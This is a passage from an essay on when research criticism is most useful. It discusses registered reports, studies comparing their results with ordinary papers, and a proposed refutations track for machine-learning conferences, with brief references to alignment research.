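Parts of alignment research may fall within the narrow range, since some agendas have only a handful of researchers and ambiguous results. Google DeepMind's disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders may be an example. If everyone had dropped the method after those tests, the teams in Anthropic's auditing game would have lacked a useful tool. But nobody has measured whether the field as a whole meets the model's conditions. The model is also about sharing experimental results, and most of the programmer's critics have none to share. If they argue that every plan of her kind must fail, their case doesn't rest on an unlucky result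 that more attempts would correct.

Hiding bad results would be a poor remedy, since other people may be relying on the method. A funder could get the same benefit by publishing all results and paying a few people to continue with an unpopular method until they have tested it properly. Ben would then know about Ana's failures and still have a reason to go on.

### Reviewing a study before its results exist

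Scientific journals have found a way to move criticism to a more useful time. In an ordinary journal, reviewers first see a study when it is finished. If they find a flaw in its design, the author has already wasted the work, and if the result is dull, they may reject a perfectly good study. A *registered report*, which the journal *Cortex* began offering in 2013, splits the review in two:

1. The researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data.
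2. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the researchers can still change it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
4. The researchers carry it out.
5. Reviewers check that they followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the data.

This puts into practice Popper's demand that scientists say in advance what would refute their theories. It also protects researchers from critics who object to a method only after seeing a result they dislike.

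The format seems to make a large difference to what gets published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. The first hypothesis found support in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may be due to the choice of question, because many of the registered reports were replications, whose authors may have doubted the original findings. But psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time, so journals and researchers were probably leaving out many failures.

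Early criticism might also make researchers timid. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) looked for this in *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports Compared with the Standard Publishing Model*. They asked 353 researchers to review standard papers and registered reports, whose plans are peer reviewed before the results are known. They compared the ratings on a scale from −4 to +4, where positive numbers favoured registered reports. Registered reports scored about 1 point higher for the rigour of their methods and 0.66 higher for overall quality, but only 0.13 higher for novelty, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Researchers choose whether to use the format, so more careful ones may have been more likely to do so. Still, there was no sign that reviewing the plans first had made the work less original.

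The programmer could use this format for the part of her plan she wants to test. Her critics would see the design before she spent 150 hours on it, and they would have to say which results would count for or against her idea. If they accepted the design and the test failed, she would still have a publication. But she can't register anything until she knows what to measure. While she is still working out what a "good" suggestion is, a formal review would come too soon, much as the judges did in the brainstorming experiments.

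### A conference track for refutations

Machine-learning researchers have a different problem with timing, because most of their formal criticism stops when a conference accepts a paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences accept misleading and flawed papers, and sometimes highlight them, but have no robust process for correcting the record afterwards. They want conferences to review and publish critiques of earlier work in a separate track, and they include a sample submission that challenges a paper chosen for an oral presentation at a leading conference in 2025.

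Proponents of a conference track for critiques think their field has too little criticism. Many people in that field also do alignment research, where the complaint is often that there is too much. Both complaints may be right, because refuting a published experiment is much harder than objecting to a forum post. A refutation may take weeks of rerunning code, and conferences mostly reward new methods. The proposed track would give critics recognition for doing this slower work.

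It would also direct criticism at claims that other researchers are already building on, rather than at ideas only a few months old. Lakatos's case for leniency is much weaker for such claims, because researchers who report that a method works have already invited others to rely on it.

Nobody has yet measured what such a track would do. Critics might use it to attack rivals or fill it with trivial corrections, which would take up authors' time just as forum comments do. But unlike forum commenters, critics would have to convince reviewers first. A competent reviewer in 1881 might have noticed that Michelson was looking for an effect twice as large as the theory predicted.
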